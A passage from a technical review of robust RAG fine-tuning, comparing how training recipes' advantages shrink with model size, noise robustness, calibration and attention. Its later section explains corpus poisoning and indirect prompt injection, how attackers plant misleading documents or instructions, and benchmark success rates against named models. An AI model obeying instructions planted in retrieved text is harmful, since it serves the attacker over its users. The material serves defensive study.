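Nearly all of the fall in the gaps happens between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 72B model is 24 times the size of the 3B model, but its gaps are slightly larger. The fall also looks larger in percentages than in points, because the smallest model has the lowest scores. On NQ, the gap at 0.5B is 6.4 times the gap at 72B in percentage terms, but only 2.7 times in points (3.05 against 1.13).

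The small gaps are hard to tell from chance. Even four equally good recipes would usually show a gap between the best and worst scores. If any two of the trained models disagreed on 10 per cent of the HotpotQA questions, with one right and the other wrong, chance in the selection of questions would produce an average gap of about 0.5 points. If they disagreed on 20 per cent, it would be about 0.8 points. The actual gaps from 3B upwards are between 0.1 and 0.8 points on HotpotQA and between 0.7 and 1.1 on NQ. Ding and colleagues also left each model's sampling temperature at its default, which adds some randomness. The rise from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent between 3B and 32B on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that document choice starts to matter again.

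RetRobust is the most elaborate of the four recipes, but it had no advantage over top-1 training that could shrink as models grew. It beat top-1 training in only three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.23 points, and had the lowest HotpotQA score at 0.5B. The advantage of golden documents, which take some effort to identify, did shrink in this series.

The series also can't be compared directly with gaps that include more training methods. Qwen2.5-7B's gap on HotpotQA is 15.5 per cent with all of its methods included, but 0.8 per cent with only these four. Most of the difference comes from golden-only training without a fallback, which scored 26.37. Comparing the 15.5 per cent with the 72B model's 2.2 per cent would make the effect of size look steep, mainly because the 72B figure excludes that one bad method.

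### Llama and Mistral

Ding and colleagues trained two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with the same four recipes. The gap was smaller for the larger model in three of the four comparisons.

| Release | HotpotQA, smaller model | HotpotQA, 70B | NQ, smaller model | NQ, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B) | 3.6% | 5.7% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 3.4% | 2.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

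The exception is Llama 2 on HotpotQA, where RetRobust's elaborate mixture became more useful with size. It scored 0.5 points below top-1 training at 7B and 0.8 points above it at 70B. On NQ, the 70B model's scores for top-1 and random documents are identical to two decimals in both EM and F1, which looks like a copying error. The repeated score is neither the highest nor the lowest, so an error would change the gap between those two only if the correct score lay outside their range.

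Llama-2-70B also has wider gaps than the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on both question sets. On NQ, Mistral-7B has a gap of 6.8 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, has a gap of 2.8 per cent. Above a few billion parameters, model family therefore seems to matter at least as much as size.

A model's score doesn't predict its gap well either. Mistral-7B scored 44.35 EM on NQ, higher than any Qwen2.5 model, but its gap was also larger than that of every Qwen2.5 model except the 0.5B. The training settings may contribute to these differences. Ding and colleagues report a single learning rate for every model. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters, and a rate that suits one model size or family can be too low or too high for another.

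### Do small models need golden documents and large ones random documents?

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that small models do better with golden documents and large models with random ones. The table shows the EM score with random documents minus the score with golden ones, so a positive number means the score was higher with random documents.

| Model | HotpotQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.01 | −3.05 |
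| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.20 | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.11 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.03 | +0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.13 | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.02 | +1.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.27 | +1.66 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.63 | +1.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.46 | +2.02 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.74 | −1.09 |

On NQ, the Qwen2.5 results fit the claim well. Random documents do better relative to golden ones with each increase in model size, and overtake them between 3B and 7B. On HotpotQA, the two are almost equal from 3B upwards. The distinction may matter less there because a HotpotQA question usually needs two passages, and the golden document is only one of them.

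The Llama models don't fit this pattern. Random documents already had a clear lead on NQ at 7B and 8B, and the lead did not grow with size. For Llama-3-70B, random documents produced the lowest EM of the four recipes on both question sets, but F1 was 0.56 points higher than with golden documents on HotpotQA and 0.01 points higher on NQ. The random-document model's answers overlapped just as much with the references, so the lower EM probably reflects different wording. Llama-3-70B is therefore a weak counterexample, and it does not support the idea that random documents become better as models grow.

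A likely reason for the 0.5B result is that a very small model still has to learn to extract an answer from a passage. Golden documents give it more practice at this than random ones. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that untrained models of up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85 to 100 per cent of the time, even when the passage contained it. Models did far better in other tests, such as the replication in which Llama-2-7B answered 81 per cent of questions correctly from a golden passage. The 2026 paper separates questions a model can already answer by itself from those it can't, so its failure rates may apply only to the harder group.

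Small models are also more easily misled. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) measured how many correct answers stay correct when noisy documents replace good ones, and found Llama-3.2-1B more sensitive than Llama-3-8B. Training on both distractors and answers written by a stronger model gave the best balance between robustness and overall performance. A small model may therefore need both kinds of training, which is hard to provide with a single document per question.

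### Later studies that vary size

Ding and colleagues didn't test adversarial losses in their size series, so it can't show whether the benefit of RAAT, ATM or the variance penalty falls with size. The series includes only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It has no reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and no models from 2026. Few other researchers have used several methods to train large models for RAG. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025) limits its comparison of trained methods to Llama-3-8B because such results for the 70B model are "difficult to obtain".

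Tian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Data Generation Framework for RAG Adaptation*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B with the same settings on three sets of questions. Their program, RAGen, wrote questions by combining evidence from several parts of a document, while two existing programs used one passage at a time. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order but not necessarily adjacent. The table shows the gap in ROUGE-L between the best and worst training sets.

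| Subject of the documents | Gap at 1.5B | Gap at 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Food security | 37.5% | 17.3% |
| Trade policy | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| AI in business | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The gap fell by more than half on every subject, over the same range of model sizes where most of the fall occurred in Ding and colleagues' series. But all three training sets used golden passages, so the experiment varied the quality of the questions and answers rather than the amount of noise. RAGen's data produced the best model every time. On two subjects, the 3B model scored slightly lower than the 1.5B model when both were trained on RAGen's data, and the gap narrowed there because the larger model did better with the poorer data.

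In a separate test by Tian and colleagues, adding distractors during training still helped a 3B model considerably. With three retrieved passages in each prompt, the model scored 0.314 after training on golden passages alone and 0.407 after training with two distractors added, a gain of 30 per cent. They did not repeat this test at 1.5B. The gaps for Qwen2.5-3B in Ding and colleagues' series were tiny by comparison, which may be because the fallback gave even their "golden" models some practice with unhelpful passages. The answers in Tian and colleagues' test were also longer, which gives a model more opportunities to include something from the wrong passage.

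Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models in *Lost in the Noise*. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 30 billion parameters in total but uses about 3 billion per token, so by active parameters it is no larger than the Qwen3-4B model in the same experiment.

The researchers trained both models on questions with distractors in three ways. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning, and the second was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third added a reward for finding the helpful information, which a judge model checked against a reference. Across 11 sets of tasks with hard negatives (misleading material that resembles the question), the third method improved the 4B model's average by 36 per cent and the 30B model's by only 7 per cent.

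But only three of those sets contain RAG questions, and their results look different. The table gives the unweighted averages of the three scores. Each score is usually the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is correct.

| Added text | Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 4B | 58.2 | 34.2 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
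| Random documents | 30B | 56.4 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Unrelated chats | 4B | 54.9 | 32.4 | 48.9 | 57.6 |
| Unrelated chats | 30B | 59.5 | 35.7 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| Hard negatives | 4B | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Hard negatives | 30B | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Compared with no training, the method with both rewards helped the 30B model more than the 4B model when the added text was random documents (a gain of 5.1 points versus a loss of 0.4) or hard negatives (gains of 4.9 versus 3.2). But the second reward, which is the elaborate part of the method, added less for the larger model in all three conditions. Its contribution fell from 4.3 points for the 4B model to 1.7 for the 30B model with random documents, from 2.3 to 1.9 with hard negatives, and from a gain of 8.7 to a loss of 1.1 with unrelated chats.

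This is the closest later parallel to Ding and colleagues' claim, and the results match theirs for elaborate methods. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the paper's scores are inconsistent. It gives two sets of scores for the untrained 30B model with hard negatives, which average 48.3 and 30.6 on the RAG questions, perhaps because they come from different versions of the model. One printed average for the 4B model is 55.5, but the scores in its row average 44.6.

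Without special training, larger models usually resist noise better, but only up to a point. *RARE* (2025), a test of robustness to retrieval, ranked Qwen3-14B above both the smaller 4B and 8B models and the larger 32B model. It also ranked Qwen3-8B above Llama-3.1-70B. In tests by Lee and colleagues, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 38.3 per cent, slightly more than the 35.4 per cent for the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash. If resistance to noise levels off, very large models could still benefit somewhat from training.

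### Why a small gap doesn't make fine-tuning useless

The gap compares trained models only with each other, so it leaves out any gain that all the training methods share. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning with any of the four recipes raised scores far more than switching from the worst recipe to the best. Before training, the model scored 25.10 EM on HotpotQA and 26.97 on NQ. The worst recipe raised these scores by 5.1 and 6.8 points, and the best added only another 0.2 and 0.9 points.

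Some of that gain comes from learning the expected answer format. Llama-2-7B's EM score on HotpotQA rose from 3.30 to 30.67 after training with golden documents, probably in large part because its answers became shorter. F1 also rises when a model leaves out extra words, so neither metric can distinguish this effect from better use of documents.

Two fine-tuning recipes might also score almost the same even though both make the model worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 30B model's average on RAG questions with hard negatives from 48.3 to 30.4, which they attribute to the model forgetting skills it already had. Ding and colleagues published no scores from before fine-tuning for the other Qwen2.5 sizes, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning itself helps a 72B model more or less than a 3B one.

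## Why might capable models need less elaborate training?

The most likely reason is that newer models already have more of the skills this training teaches. Larger models usually lose less accuracy to noise before any fine-tuning, and newer ones already know how to answer briefly from documents. Ding and colleagues propose three other reasons: newer models are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, do well on new question sets after simple training, and attend to the right document. Their data give these reasons little support, and they acknowledge that the exact mechanism is unclear.

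### Robustness before training

If noise barely affects a model, training against noise can improve it only a little. The table shows how many F1 points the six untrained models lost to each type of noise in Fang and colleagues' tests, which always included a golden passage.

| Model | F1, golden alone | Lost to irrelevant noise | Lost to relevant noise | Lost to counterfactual noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
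| Llama-2-7B | 65.6 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.4 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 62.6 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 67.5 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Averaged over the three kinds of noise, Llama 2 lost 11.9 points at 7B, 6.7 at 13B and 4.8 at 70B. A method that removed all the damage could therefore add less than half as many points at 70B as at 7B. The 70B model would still benefit, because counterfactual noise harmed it too.

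Robustness to noise depends on more than model size. Qwen-7B lost 1.1 points to irrelevant noise, while Llama-2-7B lost 9.4, so how the developers built or trained these models also matters.

Simple training also provides some of this robustness. After training only on golden passages, with no noisy ones, Llama-2-7B lost only 7.1 points to relevant noise and 7.2 to counterfactual noise, almost the same losses as the untrained 13B model. Learning to find an answer and state it briefly may have been enough to prevent many of the errors, which would leave less for an elaborate method to fix.

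### Eleven models with ordinary search results

Larger models look less robust when the comparison is with their own answers from memory. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, a third each from NQ, HotpotQA and ASQA, a set of questions that need longer answers. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead of constructing noise, the researchers gave each model between 5 and 100 passages from two ordinary search methods, in three different orders. They then measured three things:

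- **No-degradation rate:** how often the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them.
- **Size robustness:** how often the answer with a given number of documents is at least as good as with every smaller number.
- **Order robustness:** how little the correctness of the answer varies when the same documents appear in a different order.

All 11 models scored above 80 per cent on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but robustness did not rise consistently with size. Llama-3.1-8B was more robust overall than Llama-3.1-70B.

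Cao and colleagues trace this reversal mainly to the no-degradation rate. Larger models know more answers, so they have more to lose when documents mislead them. Since a model can only get worse on a question that it would have answered correctly alone, the rate works out as

$$\text{NDR} = 1 - P(\text{right alone}) \times P(\text{wrong with documents} \mid \text{right alone})$$

Suppose documents spoil one in five of the answers that each of two models would have got right alone. If the smaller model knows 30 per cent of the answers, documents spoil 6 per cent of the total, so its robustness rate is 94 per cent. If the larger model knows 60 per cent, documents spoil 12 per cent, so its rate is 88 per cent. The smaller model scores higher even though documents are equally likely to spoil an answer that either model knows. A model that was always wrong would score 100 per cent on all three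 measures, so a weak model's high robustness score may partly reflect how few answers it knows.

The spoiled answers still matter to users. Mistral Large scored higher than o3-mini without documents but lower with them, and its own score fell when it was given documents. Documents spoiled its answers to about 14 per cent of the questions. If each model had kept every answer it knew, its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, therefore has considerable room to improve, but Cao and colleagues trained no models, so they can't show whether training would achieve this.

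One alternative that takes less compute than training was to have the model answer from memory first, then give it that draft along with the documents. This made the models more robust, but it could also lower the best score they reached with retrieval, because a model that relies more on its memory will fail to use some good documents as well as bad ones.

Documents can also affect an answer in ways that robustness to noise doesn't cover. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features unrelated to a document's meaning, such as its format. In the 2025 version of the paper, they describe making altered copies of each document, using 13 kinds of change, and checking that each copy and its original implied each other. They conclude that sensitivity to such features is widespread in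 RAG.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Cao and colleagues tested no models newer than early 2025, and Fang and colleagues tested even older ones.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models are inherently more confident in reliable answers than in unreliable ones. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. The table shows average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong answers on HotpotQA, in percentage points.

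| Model | Untrained | Golden documents | Random documents | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.02 | 9.53 | 11.91 | 12.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.23 | 10.96 | 12.83 | 15.16 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.34 | 12.46 | 15.16 | 17.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.98 | 12.34 | 15.64 | 15.84 |

The untrained difference rose from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but fell slightly from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5. It also fell between the two Qwen models on the other three question sets, most sharply on WebQuestions, from 5.3 to 1.6. Ding and colleagues report that the choice of training method came to matter less in both families, so an increase that happened only in the Llama models can't be the general cause.

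The negative figure for Llama 2 is also doubtful. The untrained model has an EM of only 3.3, which puts about 244 of 7,405 answers in its "right" group. Many of its other answers were probably marked wrong only because they were too long to match, so the comparison is partly between short and long answers.

A better test of the explanation is whether the variance penalty's advantage over random documents shrinks in more capable models. For Qwen it fell from 1.9 points to 0.2, but for Llama it grew from 0.5 points with Llama 2 to 2.3 with Llama 3.

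The difference that Ding and colleagues measured and called "calibration" is closer to discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model is normally called calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent, and likewise at every other level. A model that always reported 30 per cent confidence and was right 30 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

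By the usual standard, Llama-3-8B was badly calibrated. Its average confidence was 97.5 per cent when right and 91.3 per cent when wrong, and it was right on 23.3 per cent of questions by EM. Its overall confidence was therefore

$$0.233 \times 97.5 + 0.767 \times 91.3 \approx 92.8 \text{ per cent}$$

or about 69 points above its accuracy. After training with the variance penalty, the excess was about 51 points. EM exaggerates both figures by rejecting correct answers with different wording. The average token probability exaggerates them too, because an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has an average of 0.9 but a total probability of only 0.66.

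Even good discrimination would not directly explain the result, because a model with low confidence in a wrong answer still gives that answer unless it can decline or search again. The models in these experiments had to answer every question.

### Transfer to new question sets

A second proposal is that capable models generalise well after simple training. To test this, Ding and colleagues trained each model on HotpotQA and evaluated it on the other three question sets. Training with random documents worked about as well as training with the variance penalty. Llama-3-8B trained with random documents scored 0.2 F1 points higher on NQ, 0.4 higher on TriviaQA and 1.2 lower on WebQuestions.

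But random documents did about as well on Llama-2-7B too, where the differences were 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 points. The elaborate method therefore had no overall transfer advantage on the older model that could have disappeared on the newer one. This supports simple training for both models but doesn't explain why the gap between methods changed.

The table shows the range of F1 scores across six training methods after training on HotpotQA. It leaves out golden-only training without a fallback, because that method discards some of the questions.

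| Test set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| WebQuestions | 3.15 | 3.37 | 1.66 | 3.84 |

The range narrowed by 0.5 to 1.1 points in both families on NQ and TriviaQA. It widened in both families on WebQuestions, but that dataset is small.

The transfer test casts doubt on the variance penalty's success with Llama 2. The penalty beat random documents by 4.0 F1 points on HotpotQA, but averaged 0.3 points lower than random documents on the three new question sets. It is meant to help a model in unfamiliar conditions, but here it helped only with the kind of question used in training. One possible reason, as with RAAT, is that the model got extra practice by seeing each training question with several sets of documents.

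### Attention to the right document

The third proposal is that powerful models learn to attend to the right document even with simple training. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with one question, for which they averaged the attention each layer gave to each document. Whether the model was trained with the variance penalty, with random documents or with top-1 documents, its attention in layers 9 to 16 focused on the document with the answer. The untrained model did not focus on that document and answered incorrectly.

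One question isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The comparison is also between training methods, but testing the explanation requires comparing weaker and stronger models. Even a consistent pattern would not prove that the attention caused the correct answer, since a model can attend to a passage without using it. Researchers could test this by reducing the attention to the golden document and checking whether the answer changes.

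### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Researchers who study images had already found that elaborate losses often add little. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods for training a classifier in several settings, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works in a new one. They used seven sets of images and tried 20 random choices of training settings for each method and test. They repeated this three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

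No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The table shows four of the nine. The coloured digits are a version of the test described earlier, in which a digit's colour is a misleading clue.

| Method | Average accuracy, seven sets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
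| Worst-group training | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL, which aligns features across settings | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

Invariant risk minimisation gained 11.7 points on coloured digits when the researchers chose its settings using the test data, but nothing when they used only training data. A developer who doesn't know what the new data will look like would not get that gain.

Ordinary training also did better than other researchers' best published results on four of the image sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the reasons were a larger network, more varied training images, careful tuning and, on one set, more training data. They did not separate these causes, and they note that the competing methods might also improve under similar conditions.

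The nine methods include the original invariant risk minimisation and the worst-group method that resembles RAAT, but not the variance penalty. If the result for these methods carries over to RAG, the gap between elaborate and simple training should be small at every model size, rather than starting large and shrinking, once researchers tune each method properly. The large gap on Llama 2 could then mean that the simple methods needed better settings on that model. Ding and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their experiments can't rule this out.

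Varying the training images teaches a classifier to ignore whatever the researchers vary, and varying the training documents could do the same for a language model. This fits the finding that most of RAAT's lead over RetRobust came from its data rather than its special losses.

### Can fine-tuning teach a model to filter noise?

*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, January 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that recognising noise takes a large model, but that standard fine-tuning is poorly suited to teaching one to ignore it.

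In the example "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?", a model must connect "exhausted" with "Bob" in the same sentence and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question to identify the word as relevant. Attention compares only two tokens at a time, so the model has to combine the results of several comparisons.

For a single layer, Liu and colleagues derive a minimum size. If n is the length of the documents and h the number of bits needed to judge one token's relevance, the layer can do the task only if

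$$m\,p\,H \gtrsim \frac{n\,h}{\log\log n}$$

where m is the number of values that represent each token, p their precision in bits and H the number of attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. The required size therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the documents. For models with many layers, the corresponding claim is a conjecture.

If this part of the argument is right, larger models should filter noise better, as they did in Fang and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues expect that Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 values per token, is already large enough in theory. But the argument gives no exact size threshold, and a model that is large enough to do the task won't necessarily learn it.

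The second part is about fine-tuning. A model turns raw attention scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment u to each raw score. Ideally, it would push the scores of noise tokens far down and leave the relative weights of the relevant tokens as they were. To keep the relevant weights within a proportion ε of their ideal values, the adjustments to those tokens must be almost equal:

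$$\max_{j\,\text{relevant}} u_j - \min_{j\,\text{relevant}} u_j \;\lesssim\; \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the largest and smallest adjustments can differ by only about 0.05. Suppose two relevant tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If fine-tuning adds 3 to both scores, the weights stay the same. If it adds 3 to the first and 3.5 to the second, the weights become 0.48 and 0.52, so the less important token gets more attention.

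To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues pass the adjustment through a curve that is steep near zero and then flattens. With the curve's limit set to 3, adjustments of 1.5 and 2 become about 2.7 and 2.9, which moves two relevant tokens closer together. Adjustments of 1.5 and −1.5 become 2.7 and −2.7, which moves relevant tokens further from noise. Beyond the limit the curve rises again, so the model can still rank tokens that are highly relevant.

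The theorem assumes that the original attention to relevant tokens was ideal, but fine-tuning might find a better pattern. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity. They concede that one attention head could filter while another gathers information, but doubt that fine-tuning can change an existing model that much without making it forget other skills.

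Their experiments suggest that this weakness of fine-tuning is real but small. They gave Llama-3.1-8B golden documents mixed with three noisy ones, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference. The untrained model averaged 50.2 across five question sets and two prompt orders. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters raised this to 72.0, and the new curve raised it to 74.2, so ordinary fine-tuning produced about nine tenths of the improvement. When they trained all the parameters, the curve added 1.8 points for Llama, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B.

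The limit on fine-tuning does not depend on model size, so this part of the theory gives no reason to expect the curve's advantage to shrink in larger models. Liu and colleagues trained only 7B and 8B models, so they did not test whether it does. Their argument is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding. All the training recipes in that comparison adjust attention in the ordinary way, so they could score about the same and still share a limit that only a change to the model itself would remove.

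Models are also sensitive to the order of the prompt, a weakness that size alone did not remove but ordinary fine-tuning nearly did. A language model processes text from left to right, so when the question comes last, the model cannot use it while processing the documents. Moving the question to the front raised the 8B model's average by 4.2 points before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's by 3.1 and that of a much larger Llama model by 8.5. After fine-tuning, the 8B model gained only 0.8 points from the change.

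### Earlier practice with documents

Newer models may also need less training because their developers have already done some of it. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called post-training. If this stage includes questions accompanied by documents, the model already has relevant practice when fine-tuning begins. Ding and colleagues started from post-trained models and did not control for what their post-training contained.

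The models had different scores before training. The table gives their average F1 on the four question sets before training and after training on random documents. It also gives the range across the six methods used in the transfer test, but here the models were trained directly on each question set.

| Model | Untrained | Random documents | Gain | Range across six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
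| Llama-2-7B | 14.08 | 53.10 | 39.02 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.97 | 58.92 | 12.95 | 2.38 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 41.41 | 49.38 | 7.97 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.59 | 51.13 | 6.54 | 0.92 |

The more a model gained from simple training, the more the choice of method mattered. Llama-3-8B scored higher than Qwen1.5-7B both before and after training, but the range of its scores across methods was no smaller, so the amount left to learn seems to predict the range better than capability does. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four models. If WebQuestions is excluded, Qwen1.5's range is wider than Llama 3's, although Llama 2 still has the widest range and Qwen2.5 the narrowest.

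Much of what the models learned applied across question sets. With random documents, all four models scored 2.5 to 3.8 F1 points higher on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA than after training on TriviaQA itself. They probably learned general habits that post-training could also teach, such as giving a short answer based on the documents.

Post-training might also have included the test questions. NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA have been public for years, and a model that has memorised their answers depends less on the documents. This would raise scores and narrow the gap between methods without making the model more robust on new questions.

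Prior exposure would explain differences between releases better than differences within one release, unless the developer trained the smaller models differently. If the Qwen2.5 models had similar post-training, size must have played a part in the wider gaps at 0.5 billion parameters. To separate the effects of size and prior exposure, researchers could take models of several sizes without post-training, give half of them practice with documents, and then compare simple and elaborate training on all of them.

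## Do the gains also shrink when documents are written to mislead?

There is little evidence that they do. In Ding and colleagues' only test with misleading documents, the gap between training methods was much smaller on Llama-3-8B than on Llama-2-7B, but those documents weren't written to fool a RAG system. When researchers planted false documents, strong models gave the attacker's answer most of the time, and model size made almost no difference within one model family.

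### Accidental noise and planted documents

Retrieval noise, such as the passage about octopuses, reaches the prompt because the retriever made a mistake. An attacker chooses text for its effect on the model, and needs only a way to add it to the collection, for example by editing a Wikipedia page. Tran and colleagues distinguish corpus poisoning, where the planted text serves as false evidence for a wrong answer, from indirect prompt injection, where it contains instructions that the model may follow instead of the user's.

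Rare weaknesses are much more dangerous when an attacker can choose which passage to plant. Suppose that one on-topic passage in a hundred would make a model answer wrongly. If the retriever returns five on-topic passages at random, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who can test 300 drafts on a similar model has a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. If robust training halves the share of harmful passages, the accidental risk falls to about 2.5 per cent, but the attacker still succeeds 78 per cent of the time and can get back to 95 per cent by testing 600 drafts. The example assumes that the drafts are independent and that whatever fools the similar model also fools the target.

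A planted document can also look like the best evidence available. Ordinary noise is often easy to spot because it is off topic or does not answer the question. An attacker can write a passage that clearly states a wrong answer and matches the question so closely that the retriever ranks it first.

A model can't always detect a misleading document by checking it against its own knowledge, because retrieval is partly meant to correct knowledge that is out of date. A model trained in 2024 would have learned that Thomas Bach is president of the International Olympic Committee, but Kirsty Coventry took over in June 2025. A genuine news report that Coventry is president and a planted report naming somebody else would both contradict what the model learned, and a model trained to favor its own knowledge over retrieved documents would reject both.

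### The RAGuard benchmark

*Worse than Zero-shot*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, introduced RAGuard, a benchmark for checking political claims. Its documents come from Reddit discussions and are supporting, misleading or unrelated. Every RAG system in the paper's experiments did worse with these documents than the same model did without documents.

RAGuard's misleading documents are actual Reddit posts, which makes them more realistic than golden passages with the answer swapped. But their writers were addressing other users, and nobody adjusted the posts to a particular retriever or model, so RAGuard lies somewhere between accidental noise and an attack.

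Ding and colleagues added RAGuard in the revised version of their paper, *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025). A third-party summary of that version gives best-to-worst gaps of 21.45 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 1.92 per cent for Llama-3-8B. These figures are unconfirmed, and the summary does not include the scores needed to check them.

Without the scores, the small gap could mean that all the methods worked or that none did. Scores of 78 and 79.5 differ by 1.92 per cent, and so do scores of 52 and 53. If half of the claims were true and half false, a score of 52 would be little better than guessing. Llama 3 might also have learned under every training method to ignore the posts and answer from memory, which would keep the gap small whatever the posts contained. Comparing each trained model's scores with and without documents would help to distinguish these possibilities.

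Even if every method did well, the result would not show the effect of model size, because Llama-3-8B is newer than Llama-2-7B but hardly larger.

### Strong models and planted text

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on ten models. They chose 100 questions for each kind of attack. If the attack needed a target answer, they chose a wrong one that the system did not give before the attack. They planted text in the collection, retrieved five passages per question with Contriever and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

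Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Five plant false evidence and two plant instructions. The table gives unweighted averages for these attacks on NQ, in per cent.

| Model | Success of false evidence | Success of planted instructions | Correct answers under all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 72 | 89 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 93 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 95 | 16 |
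| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 96 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 94 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 80 | 97 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 69 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 94 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 | 97 | 14 |
| Llama 4 | 69 | 82 | 21 |

The three GPT-4.1 models come closest to a size series here, although OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. False evidence worked about equally well on all three. It succeeded 7 points less often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With 100 questions, a success rate of 70 per cent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so most of the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

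Zhang and colleagues describe Claude as markedly more resistant than the others, but its advantage is almost entirely against planted instructions, where its rate is 25 points below GPT-4o's. Against false evidence, the two are within 2 points of each other. This is probably because a model can learn a general rule that instructions inside a retrieved document don't come from the user, while no similar rule identifies a false statement about who founded an organisation.

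On HotpotQA, six of the seven attacks had a perfect F1 score for retrieving planted text, which is possible only if the attacker supplied exactly five passages per question and all five reached the prompt. The model then had no genuine documents to use. A careful person with no other source might also believe five documents that agree, so a high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a skill that better training could teach.

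Changing the collection made far more difference than changing the model. When Zhang and colleagues expanded NQ with passages containing the correct answers, the seven attacks' average success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 78 per cent to 18 per cent, and to 7 per cent when they added more. The average retrieval score for planted text also fell, from 0.91 to 0.31 and then 0.12, so much of the protection came from genuine passages replacing planted ones in the prompt. This protection is weakest for obscure facts, which few genuine documents mention.

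All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may resist misleading documents better. Still, the results show that improvements in general ability had not solved the problem by then.

### Defences that need no retraining

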